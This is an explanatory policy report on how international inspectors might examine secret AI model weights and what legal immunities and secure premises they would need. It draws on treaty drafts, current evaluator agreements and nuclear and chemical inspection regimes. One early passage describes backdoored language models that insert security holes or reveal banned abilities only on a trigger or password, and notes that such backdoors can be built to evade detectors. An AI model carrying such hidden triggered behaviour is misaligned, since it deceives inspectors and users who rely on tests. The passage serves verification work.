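# Legal protections and secure premises for international inspectors of AI model weights

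## What are model weights, and why would international inspectors examine them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the code to run them, they reproduce the model's abilities. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, turns text into numbers and passes these through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights set how much each number counts at each step. They start out random. A training program then has the model predict pieces of text, measures the error, and calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to reduce it. After a very large number of these adjustments, the developer saves the weights as files, which it can load onto any suitable chips.

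Several governments and researchers want an international body that could check what the developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, are building. Such a body would need an inspectorate, which would send officials to check whether states or companies keep an agreement. No such inspectorate for AI exists as of December 2026. If states create one, its officials may sometimes have to examine model weights, and the first difficulty is that the files are so small.

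The size of a weights file is the number of weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the number of bytes each one takes up. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The same model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and 500 gigabytes at half a byte, though the smaller version loses some accuracy.

Nuclear inspectors can detect theft by weighing the material at a plant and comparing the result with its records of what came in and went out. A similar check works for stocks of nerve agent. It does not work for model weights, because copying the file leaves the original in place and an inventory shows nothing missing. Returning a stolen drive does not restore secrecy, since the thief may have kept another copy. For the same reason, a state that deletes a banned model in front of witnesses cannot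 prove that it deleted every copy. A thief still needs chips and working code to run the model, but avoids the expense of training it.

This difficulty arises only with models whose developers keep the weights secret, because anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

### Levels of access

Evaluators can learn a lot about a model without having its files. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) sorts access into four levels.

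With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer does. That is enough for red-teaming, a method developers already use widely, in which testers try to get a model to give forbidden help. Tlaie and Farrell scornfully liken relying on black-box access to doing biology without a microscope. The comparison is a little unfair, because a single correct protocol for making a pathogen is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability. But black-box testing cannot rule out such an ability, since nobody can try every prompt and the same model may behave differently in another setting.

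Grey-box access also gives evaluators some of the model's internals. They might see its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt, or the probabilities from which it picks the next word. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into features people can interpret. They can then check whether a worrying feature is active when the answer seems harmless. Researchers scaled this method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024. Evaluators can also add a chosen pattern to the activations and see how the answers change.

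At the third level, which Tlaie and Farrell call de facto white-box access, the evaluator can run any process on the model, including further training, without copying the parameters. The evaluator submits a job, which runs on a machine someone else controls, and receives the results. Tlaie and Farrell use "white-box access" to mean full access, including to the model's files. Many writers use "white-box" more loosely, for any access to activations, gradients or weights beyond the model's answers to prompts. The distinction would matter to an inspectorate because de facto white-box access is meant to let officials test a model without being able to take a copy. That restriction works only if someone checks what leaves the machine, because a program that can compute anything can also output the weights.

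Deeper access would help inspectors look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. For example, someone could train a model to write sound code unless a certain phrase appears in the request, in which case it inserts a security hole. A more worrying version for a treaty is a model that shows a banned ability only when its owner types a password. A black-box tester has to guess the phrase. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 word pieces and the phrase is five pieces long, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, candidates. Gradients shorten the search. They measure how much the output would change if a given input or weight changed slightly, so an evaluator can follow the steepest changes towards inputs that make the model behave oddly. Tlaie and Farrell include backdoor detection among the uses of partial access to a model's internals.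 Detection isn't guaranteed, however, and a state that plants a backdoor on purpose can design it to evade the detectors it knows about.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, raises a different problem. Developers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests, but a model may keep the underlying ability, and another short round of training can then bring it back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt frontier development, states in its *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verification by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart that no existing defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting round a model's trained rules. A model's owner always has the weights, so if an agreement limits what models can do, the public version's refusals are weak evidence of compliance. An inspector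 would want to fine-tune the model, or watch someone else do it, and compare its abilities before and after. This requires more than a chat window, but the third level of access would be enough.

The last case, perhaps the most important, is checking that the model an inspector tests is the one the developer has deployed. A developer could cheat by handing over a weaker one. The usual remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different fingerprint. If the fingerprint from the test matches the one from the deployed servers, the files are identical. Inspectors don't need to read the weights for this, but they do need to trust the machine that computes the fingerprints. MIRI suggests running the test inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and can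 prove which software it runs. MIRI adds that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Fingerprints can also differ when the models are, for most purposes, the same, because developers often round weights to fewer digits to save money.

### Checks that leave the weights alone

Many agreements would not require inspectors to examine weights. If states agreed to cap the computing power used for training, inspectors could do most of their work by checking chips and electricity use. MIRI describes officials visiting data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, all of which is possible with current technology. To find out whether a site is running a large training job, they could audit its activity logs or monitor its power draw and network traffic. Large training runs need very fast links between clusters of chips, so limiting those links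 would also limit training. One of MIRI's options involves more sensitive material, because inspectors would re-run a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and someone would have to bring the code and data to that hardware.

Daley's essay on the lessons of arms control, *Proving the Negative* (2026), also treats a limit on training compute as the most straightforward to verify. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set size in advance, and a joint secretariat compares chip records with inventories. The secretariat asks to visit a site only when the evidence points to a breach. Visits take place under managed access, which means that inspectors accept negotiated limits on what they see and the inspected country must answer their question by other means.

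These methods also have weaknesses. MIRI concedes that indirect measurements are hard to make robust against cheating, and that developers are learning to train with less computation and to spread the work over many smaller sites. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. This suggests a fairly narrow role for examining weights. It would be useful for agreements about models' abilities, and as a second step when evidence that is easier to gather has raised a suspicion. Even full access might not settle the question, since MIRI also judges that abilities are growing faster than evaluators can learn to test them.

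### Where the politics stands

Governments have begun to ask for verification in general terms. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, the Finnish president and other leaders issued a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces in full. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks", but did not specify how much access is sufficient. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such thresholds are relevant to weights because enforcing them, unlike enforcing a cap on chips, requires someone to examine the models.

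The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later it covered 21 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, on the news site The Next Web. They included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The absence of the United States and China matters most, because they dominate frontier development and an inspectorate without them would have little to inspect.

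The UN Security Council discussed the subject on 23 September. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, a co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed the Council, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic's Dario Amodei came closest to proposing inspection. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records his call for evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models and check each other's commitments. The United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China's general support for governance does not commit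 it to opening its own laboratories.

Some of the missing countries signed a declaration of 9 November. The official list of signatories, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives different totals, six countries and ten companies, and reports that the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks without signing. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The signatories named verification as a field that urgently needs results, but they left oversight with national authorities and gave no one the right to enter a laboratory. The developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practice.

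The newest plan is British. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the United Kingdom would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
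- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third could grow into inspection, but it does not yet provide for an institution, a level of access or a legal status for the experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

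Early reactions focus on the absence of the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, argues that the plan needs both countries on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report of 4 December, also cites American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. These efforts are all declarations and diplomacy. Researchers have drafted treaties that go much further, but no state is obliged to admit an AI inspector.

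### Protection in both directions

If one of these plans led to inspections, officials would work in the inspected state, within reach of its police, courts and telephone companies. Existing international organisations have legal tools to protect staff in that position, which states could extend to an AI inspectorate. Immunity shields a person from legal process such as arrest or a lawsuit. Functional immunity covers only acts done in an official capacity, while diplomatic-type immunity also covers most private acts while it lasts. Inviolability means that the authorities may not enter, search, seize or detain protected premises, papers or persons without consent. Waiver is the organisation's decision to lift an official's immunity so that a court can proceed. A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international body and its host state (the country where it has its seat or a permanent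 laboratory) that sets the status of the body's premises, staff, archives and communications.

How much of this protection a state will grant depends on what it fears the inspectors might learn. Daley recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so checking compliance required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each visit would have given assurance but also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that such bargains are rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes things an adversary can use.

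Inspectors need protection from the inspected state, which could otherwise arrest them, read their notes or seize evidence of its own breach. The state also needs protection from the inspectors, especially when they examine model weights, because the weights are themselves secret and can fit on a pocket-sized drive. If the police may not open an inspector's bag, the inspector could leave the country with a complete copy of the model.

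## What do AI treaty drafts and current evaluation agreements provide?

MIRI has published two versions of a treaty under which officials would enter data centres and test AI models. Neither version has an article on inspectors' immunities, the status of the agency's premises, or who pays if a secret leaks. The evaluators who work inside AI companies today have no special legal protection either, and they are there because the companies agreed to let them in. The European Commission can legally demand access to a model, but its powers apply only to the EU market.

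Both MIRI versions would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with its own officials, a council of fifteen states, and a secretariat modelled on that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that inspects chemical plants. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China do most of the checking instead. Those two countries would initially make up the council, and each could veto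 decisions of the central secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body.

### What inspectors could do under the MIRI drafts

The 2025 paper proposes regulating training by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than developers were using for models near the frontier in mid-2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ could start only after on-site inspectors representing the United States and China had approved it in writing. The state would first have to report all the training code and data to the Technical Body. The state would supervise and log the body's access to them, and inspectors could not take storage devices or data out of the building.

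That last rule is hard to enforce, because no article settles whether guards may search inspectors at the exit. If states later made the inspectors inviolable, guards could not search them, and compliance would depend on the inspectors' honesty.

Weights can also leave the building lawfully, because the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, up to and including the finished model. Under Article X, the body must pass everything it receives that is relevant to compliance to the American and Chinese governments, unfiltered. Under Article XIII, governments do not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Article X could therefore be read as requiring the body to send a checkpoint to the rival government, and Article XIII as grounds for refusing. The text needs a sentence stating which article prevails.

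Training code is less well protected because the exception in Article XIII covers only models. A developer in India or France would have to assume its code would end up in Washington and Beijing, unless its government insisted that officials review the code on site.

Article XIII is almost the same in both versions. In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, agency officials test models at the agency's own facilities or at monitored computing centres. Governments may learn which tests the officials ran and may receive a summary of the results. The article applies to models that developers train, or train further, within the treaty's limits. It would not cover frontier models finished before the treaty took effect, including the most valuable weights in existence at that time, unless their owners trained them further.

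The agency's Director-General may give detailed information to governments or the public if he or she considers this necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The article does not require the Director-General to consult the model's owner first. In the 2025 paper either council member could veto the disclosure, but a veto after publication would not keep the information secret. The drafters point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes detailed reports even though its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. The statute leaves room for some disclosure because the ban is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency". The MIRI clause is much broader because it lets one person release a company's secrets based on a risk whose size experts dispute.

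Under the website version of *Article X*, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the agency's call for a challenge inspection, which is a visit prompted by evidence of a breach. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect the people and vehicles leaving it. These precautions suit missiles better than model weights. Scher and colleagues note that under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a plant and x-ray some of them. But a one-terabyte weights file takes about 13 minutes to cross a connection of ten gigabits per second, and Article X does not require the site to disconnect from its network. The owner could also delete the file.

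Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the visit must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year. Inspectors must take "absolute care" to protect sensitive information and may report only pertinent information to the council. These limits are hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, which requires the Technical Body to send its inspection results unfiltered to the two governments.

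The versions differ most on who can order a visit. The first requires a majority of the fifteen-member council, while the second requires a unanimous vote by a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. An inspection in either country would therefore need that country's consent, and the 24 hours would begin only after it agreed.

The lack of an article on immunities is partly defensible. The drafters leave much of the detail to annexes, and they note that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty also left inspection details to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. But the annexes they announce mostly concern technical matters, such as the definition of an AI chip. The drafters also wrote careful legal protections for whistleblowers. No state may prosecute, sue or imprison a person for reporting a violation in good faith, or cancel that person's visa. States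 must offer whistleblowers asylum and safe-conduct papers. Revealing a whistleblower's identity without authority violates the treaty, but the drafts have no matching rule for an inspector who leaks a model.

An arrested inspector might invoke the whistleblower clause, since its definition covers public officials and anyone else with material information. This could work for an inspector who had already reported a breach, but it would not help one who had found nothing or whom the police arrested on the first morning.

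### Who employs the inspectors

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper that builds on the MIRI agreement, defines inspectors as employees of the verification authority, which might be a technical body staffed by representatives of some of the signatories. In the MIRI agreement, the inspectors who approve a training run represent the United States and China. The employer matters because it can normally waive an inspector's immunity. An international body would have little reason to shield an inspector who stole weights, but a government might have ordered the theft and so have reason to refuse a waiver.

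Arms control has precedents for both arrangements. A database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre describes 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in treaties from 1959 to 2015, including who inspects, what the inspection is for and how much access the inspectors get. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reports that in 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties, the two states inspect each other.

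Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues report in *Who Watches?* that states inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties. Of the 38 mechanisms in multilateral treaties, 53% use mutual inspection, 26% use a body created by the treaty, and 21% use an existing outside body. Mutual inspection is therefore the most common arrangement in multilateral treaties too, though by a much smaller margin. Across both kinds of treaty, international bodies account for only 21% of the mechanisms but carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications.

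The second team also reports that international bodies tend to get access to wider areas, while states that inspect each other look more closely at particular items. Examining a weights file is among the closest kinds of inspection, so if the pattern held for AI, states might accept an international agency in their data centres but still want to negotiate access to the weights with one rival at a time.

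There are good reasons to be cautious about these percentages. The 99 mechanisms come from 33 treaties by the first team's count and 31 by the second's, so they are not independent cases, and one long treaty can contribute several entries. A single entry may also represent a great deal of work. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

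The database covers only agreements that states reached, so it omits failed negotiations such as the 1963 talks on a full test ban. The counts reflect only what negotiators wrote down, so a mechanism that caught violations counts the same as one that nobody used. They also cannot show that having two parties causes mutual inspection. Many of the bilateral treaties are between Washington and Moscow, which had the staff to inspect each other and were reluctant to let anyone else do it. The published results do not cover whether the inspected state could arrest an inspector.

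The two teams drew different advice from the same data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new multilateral organisation modelled on the OPCW. Continuous monitoring of computing would come first and visits second, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. They want the trigger to be automatic because states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. The MIRI paper's requirement of unanimity has the same weakness. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight between a government and a laboratory, and build the international body over the longer term. The 95% figure describes pairs of states, so it doesn't support their near-term advice about a government and a company, though that advice may well be sensible.

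Other proposals would rely less on visiting officials. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification. Three use security features in AI chips or devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on frontier development can take forms that outsiders can verify and audit. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes draft treaty text for a joint project to build human-level AI, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which states jointly ran communications satellites. Member states in a shared project would have less need to inspect each other's laboratories, but they would still need rules for their own staff, who would be working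 beside the most sensitive weights.

### The access evaluators have now

No existing inspectorate can fill the gap. The OPCW published a report on AI and chemical weapons in March 2026 and wants AI companies to engage with it. But according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, the OPCW cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its evaluations for outside review.

AI companies themselves have given outsiders the deepest access known. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire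 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison holds for their daily work but not for their authority. Scher and colleagues give two examples of inspectors who are on site by law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and an American slaughterhouse may not operate unless federal inspectors are present. A plant owner who dislikes their findings cannot remove them. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and a company that has granted access by contract can generally end it, though it may owe damages or face embarrassment. A week after the announcement, Aswad (2026) asked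 in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the scheme would produce meaningful oversight. METR's right to publish without a veto is a strength, but it would be stronger if Anthropic could not decide alone whether METR stays.

Governments have more authority than METR, but in the United States and Britain they also rely mostly on developers' consent. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* describes vetting by the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as voluntary and CAISI's $15 million budget as too small for systematic work. The White House nevertheless makes the final decision on releases, through executive orders and export controls. A developer that refuses vetting therefore takes a risk, even though no statute requires it to cooperate.

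The American reviews also involve government secrets. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains that officials test models against classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. A bill before Congress would add independent audits. Classified tests are harder for a developer to train against, but they would be hard to hand to an international inspectorate because the United States would have to show them to foreign officials.

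Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory right to demand one. Its staff and those of its American counterpart are public servants, who can be prosecuted under their own countries' laws for disclosing certain secrets. American law, for example, makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal, without authority, trade secrets learned on the job. These laws give developers some protection at home, but they would reassure a Chinese developer much less, since the prosecutor would work for the government that had gained from the leak.

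The European Union has gone furthest in making access compulsory. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access through the model's programming interface or other suitable technical means, including access to source code. It may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the Act's original timetable, these powers applied from 2 August 2026.

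Article 92 does not mention weights. Its phrase about other technical means seems broad enough to include them, but a company could argue, in many cases correctly, that a powerful interface would serve the purpose. Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it against intrusion, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The company cannot veto the Commission's findings, but it can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

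Unlike METR's staff, Commission officials also have functional immunity. A protocol to the EU treaties protects them from legal proceedings in every member state over what they do and say in their official capacity, even after they leave their jobs. The Commission must waive this immunity whenever doing so would not harm the Union's interests. The independent experts it appoints under Article 92 are not officials, so they do not get the immunity automatically. The protocol also does not bind the United States, where many of the companies keep their models. The Commission's powers reach American companies because they want to sell in Europe, and a treaty body would not have that leverage.

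### How a contract differs from an immunity

METR's agreement with Anthropic can settle which systems METR's staff may use and what they may publish. But a contract binds only the parties that sign it, so the agreement cannot stop the police from searching an evaluator's laptop with a warrant or a court from ordering the evaluator to testify. An immunity does bind the police and the courts, usually because their state has accepted it in a treaty.

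When the evaluator is at fault, a contract also protects the developer better than the evaluator, while immunity does the reverse. If a METR employee copied a model's weights, Anthropic could sue for breach of confidence, and a prosecutor could bring charges the same day. If an international inspector with diplomatic-type immunity copied them, the court would have to wait for a waiver. If the inspector had functional immunity, the prosecutor could argue that theft is not part of an inspector's job, but someone would first have to decide whether the copying was an official act.

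A contract may be enough to protect American evaluators at an American company, because they can expect the local courts to treat a dispute with the company as an ordinary commercial matter. If they worked under the same contract at a Chinese laboratory, checking whether China was complying with a treaty, they would depend on the police and courts of the government they were checking. Chinese evaluators checking American compliance in California would likewise depend on American police and courts.

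## What legal immunities do nuclear and chemical inspectors have?

For more than sixty years, treaties have protected arms inspectors from the governments they inspect, mainly through two kinds of immunity. IAEA inspectors have functional immunity, with extra protection during missions. OPCW inspectors have diplomatic-type immunity, as did the American and Soviet officials who inspected each other's missile sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which ended in 2019.

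### Functional immunity at the IAEA

The IAEA's Statute entitles the agency and its staff to the immunities they need for their work, and leaves the details to separate agreements with member states. The main one is the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959). It generally follows an earlier convention for the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, because the UN General Assembly wanted similar rules across the UN system.

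Under the agreement, staff are immune from lawsuits and prosecutions over what they say, write and do in their official capacity. This immunity alone would not stop the police from arresting an inspector first and arguing later about whether the act was official. Staff therefore get more protection while inspecting or travelling to and from an inspection. States may not arrest or detain them or seize their baggage. Their papers are inviolable, and they may send messages in code, by courier or in sealed bags.

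These extra protections apply only "so far as is necessary for the effective exercise" of an inspector's functions. A police officer who caught an inspector driving drunk on a day off could argue that nuclear safeguards do not require the inspector's release. British law makes the same division for outside experts who inspect for the IAEA. *Part V Experts* of the British rules gives them immunity from suit only for official acts, but a diplomat's protection from arrest while they are working. Only the agency's Director General and the deputies have full diplomatic status.

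Member states must accept the 1959 agreement separately from the Statute, and they may attach reservations. INFCIRC/153, the standard safeguards agreement for members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, fills most of the gap this leaves. Under paragraph 10, a state that has accepted the 1959 agreement applies it on the terms it accepted. Any other state must grant the agency's staff enough immunity to do their work effectively, and may not be better off than the states that accepted. An inspector's legal position can therefore vary somewhat between countries.

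### Diplomatic-type immunity at the OPCW and under the INF Treaty

Much like the IAEA's Statute, Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives OPCW staff the immunities they need to work independently and leaves the details to later agreements. The decision on the organisation's headquarters agreement, OPCW (1997), refers back to this provision. But under Article VIII, staff carrying out inspections get a longer list of protections, set out in Part II of the convention's Verification Annex. Every state accepts these protections by joining, because the annexes bind states as firmly as the articles do, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains.

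The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, defines chemical weapons inspectors' immunities mostly by reference to the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Inspectors have a diplomat's inviolability, so the authorities may not arrest or detain them. The inspected state cannot prosecute them for official or private acts while they are in the country. Nobody can sue them there either, except over a few private matters such as inheritances, land they own and side businesses. They also do not have to testify in court.

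The annex on inspectors in the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) refers to the same articles of the Vienna Convention as the OPCW annex, often in the same words. The OPCW annex, finished a few years later, adds rules on samples, equipment, codes and travel through other countries. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which is not yet in force, has nearly the same clauses on waiver and abuse as the OPCW annex.

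The treaties give only the general reason that inspectors must be able to work effectively, so explaining why their immunities differ requires some inference. The IAEA's inspectors were international civil servants, for whom a template already existed, and in its early years the agency mostly inspected projects for which states had asked for its help. INF inspectors were officials of a rival superpower and had no international organisation behind them. The United States and the Soviet Union both knew the rules for diplomats and had a strong incentive to respect them, because each had inspectors on the other's territory. A European agreement on observing military exercises, concluded in Stockholm in 1986, had already applied the diplomatic rules to inspectors. When Britain extended them to Soviet inspectors at American missile bases on its territory, the minister David Mellor gave effective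 inspection as the reason, according to the April debate in Hansard (1988).

OPCW inspectors are international staff, like those of the IAEA, but they may have to enter a suspected site at short notice against its owner's wishes. The study *Los privilegios e inmunidades* (2015, Spanish edition) links the complexity of the OPCW's rules on privileges and immunities to the intrusiveness of this kind of verification.

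| Protection | IAEA | OPCW | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest and detention | Barred during missions, so far as the work requires | Barred, as for a diplomat | Barred, as for a diplomat |
| Lawsuits and prosecution | Immune for official acts only | Immune from all prosecution and most lawsuits | Same as OPCW |
| Papers | Inviolable, but the state and the agency may agree security precautions | Inviolable | Inviolable |
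| Samples | No separate clause; agency property is immune from search and seizure | Inviolable, subject to the convention's sampling rules | No clause |
| Equipment | Covered as agency property | Approved items inviolable, but the state may check them | State examines items on entry and may impound them; aircraft inviolable |
| Living quarters | No clause for inspectors' lodgings | Inviolable | Inviolable for resident inspectors only |
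| Coded communication | Codes, couriers and sealed bags | Codes | No right to codes; telephone link to the embassy |
| Transit through third states | Covered in states that accepted the agreement | Covered in member states | No clause |
| How long it lasts | Mission and journeys; permanently for official acts | Arrival to departure; permanently for official acts | Same as OPCW |
| Who may waive immunity | The agency, which must do so in some cases | The Director-General | The inspecting country |

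The IAEA has "the right and the duty" to waive an inspector's immunity when the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. The OPCW's Director-General "may" waive it in similar circumstances, as could the inspecting country under the INF Treaty. This difference between a duty and an option would matter a great deal after a theft, which a later section discusses.

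States also have different remedies if inspectors abuse their immunity. All three treaties start with consultations, which under the OPCW and INF rules aim to establish whether an abuse occurred and to prevent another. Under the IAEA agreement, if the two sides cannot agree, they can take the question to the International Court of Justice. A state that proves its case may withhold the abused privilege, provided it does not stop the agency from doing its main work. Under the INF inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online, a country could have an inspector removed at once for breaking the inspection rules or committing a crime.

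### Who decides whether an act was official

Functional immunity depends on someone deciding whether an act was part of the job. Under the diplomatic model, the question mostly arises after the inspector has left, when only official acts remain protected. The International Court of Justice has addressed this question in two advisory opinions about UN human rights experts, both interpreting the UN's 1946 immunities convention. The IAEA's agreement has very similar wording for experts and the same route to the Court, so the reasoning probably applies to that agreement too.

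The first case concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom a UN body had asked to report on human rights and young people. Romania would not let him travel to Geneva to present his work. In its 1989 opinion the Court found that the convention protected him as an expert on a mission even though he was not a UN employee. The protection applied whether or not he travelled, and he could rely on it against his own government. The Court did not decide who determines which acts the immunity covers.

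That came up ten years later, in the International Court of Justice's *Immunity from Legal Process* (1999). Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In 1995 he told a magazine that one Malaysian case looked like "a very obvious, perhaps even glaring example of judge-choosing". Two companies sued him for defamation, and three more lawsuits followed. The UN Secretary-General told Malaysia that Cumaraswamy had spoken in his official capacity and was therefore immune. The Malaysian government did not pass this finding on to its courts, which decided they could hear the case and consider his immunity during the proceedings. Malaysia's Federal Court described him as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information" and refused him leave to appeal.

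The International Court of Justice found, by fourteen votes to one, that he was immune. It held that the Secretary-General must first assess whether the UN's agents acted within their functions. The government must pass that finding on to its courts, which must deal with immunity before anything else and may set the finding aside only "for the most compelling reasons". If the UN and the state still disagree, either can press for the dispute to go to the International Court, whose opinion both must accept as decisive.

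The UN wanted the Court to confirm that the Secretary-General's authority was exclusive, but the body that requested the opinion asked a different question, which the Court answered. In practice, the head of an organisation gets a strong presumption in their favour but not the final say. The Court added that the UN may still have to compensate people its agents harm, through its own procedures rather than national courts.

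The main weakness of this system is that it is slow. Nearly three and a half years passed between the magazine article and the Court's opinion. In the meantime, Cumaraswamy received bills for about $215,000 in costs, which the Court unanimously held he should not have to bear. Britain's *Arms Control and Disarmament (Privileges and Immunities) Act 1988* provides a faster method. If there is a dispute over whether an arms inspector is entitled to immunity, a minister's certificate is conclusive evidence of any fact it states. But the minister belongs to the government under inspection, so this helps only if that government wants to protect the inspector.

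The treaty creating an AI inspectorate would have to set out how to settle such disputes. The International Court of Justice gives advisory opinions only to bodies authorised under the UN Charter, so an organisation that the United States and China set up outside the UN could not simply ask for one. The two countries could agree on arbitration or let the head of the inspectorate decide.

### Which protections would suit an AI inspector

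Protection from arrest and immunity from lawsuits over official work could both apply to AI inspectors unchanged. An AI company that loses customers after inspectors report a banned training run would have a reason to sue them, and could afford to. A rule against making inspectors testify would also be useful. Without it, an American court hearing a trade secrets case could order an inspector to describe what they had seen in a Chinese laboratory.

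The Mazilu opinion is also relevant because many of the people qualified to examine frontier models are American or Chinese, or work in one of those countries. Inspectors may need protection from their own government as much as from the inspected state's, especially if they plan to return home. An AI treaty should state that immunity for official acts also applies in an inspector's home country.

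**Papers** meant letters and files to the negotiators of the Vienna Convention in 1961. Inspectors now keep their notes on laptops, and a court would probably treat those notes as papers, since the rule would otherwise protect very little. But then the inspected state could not search the laptops for a copy of a model.

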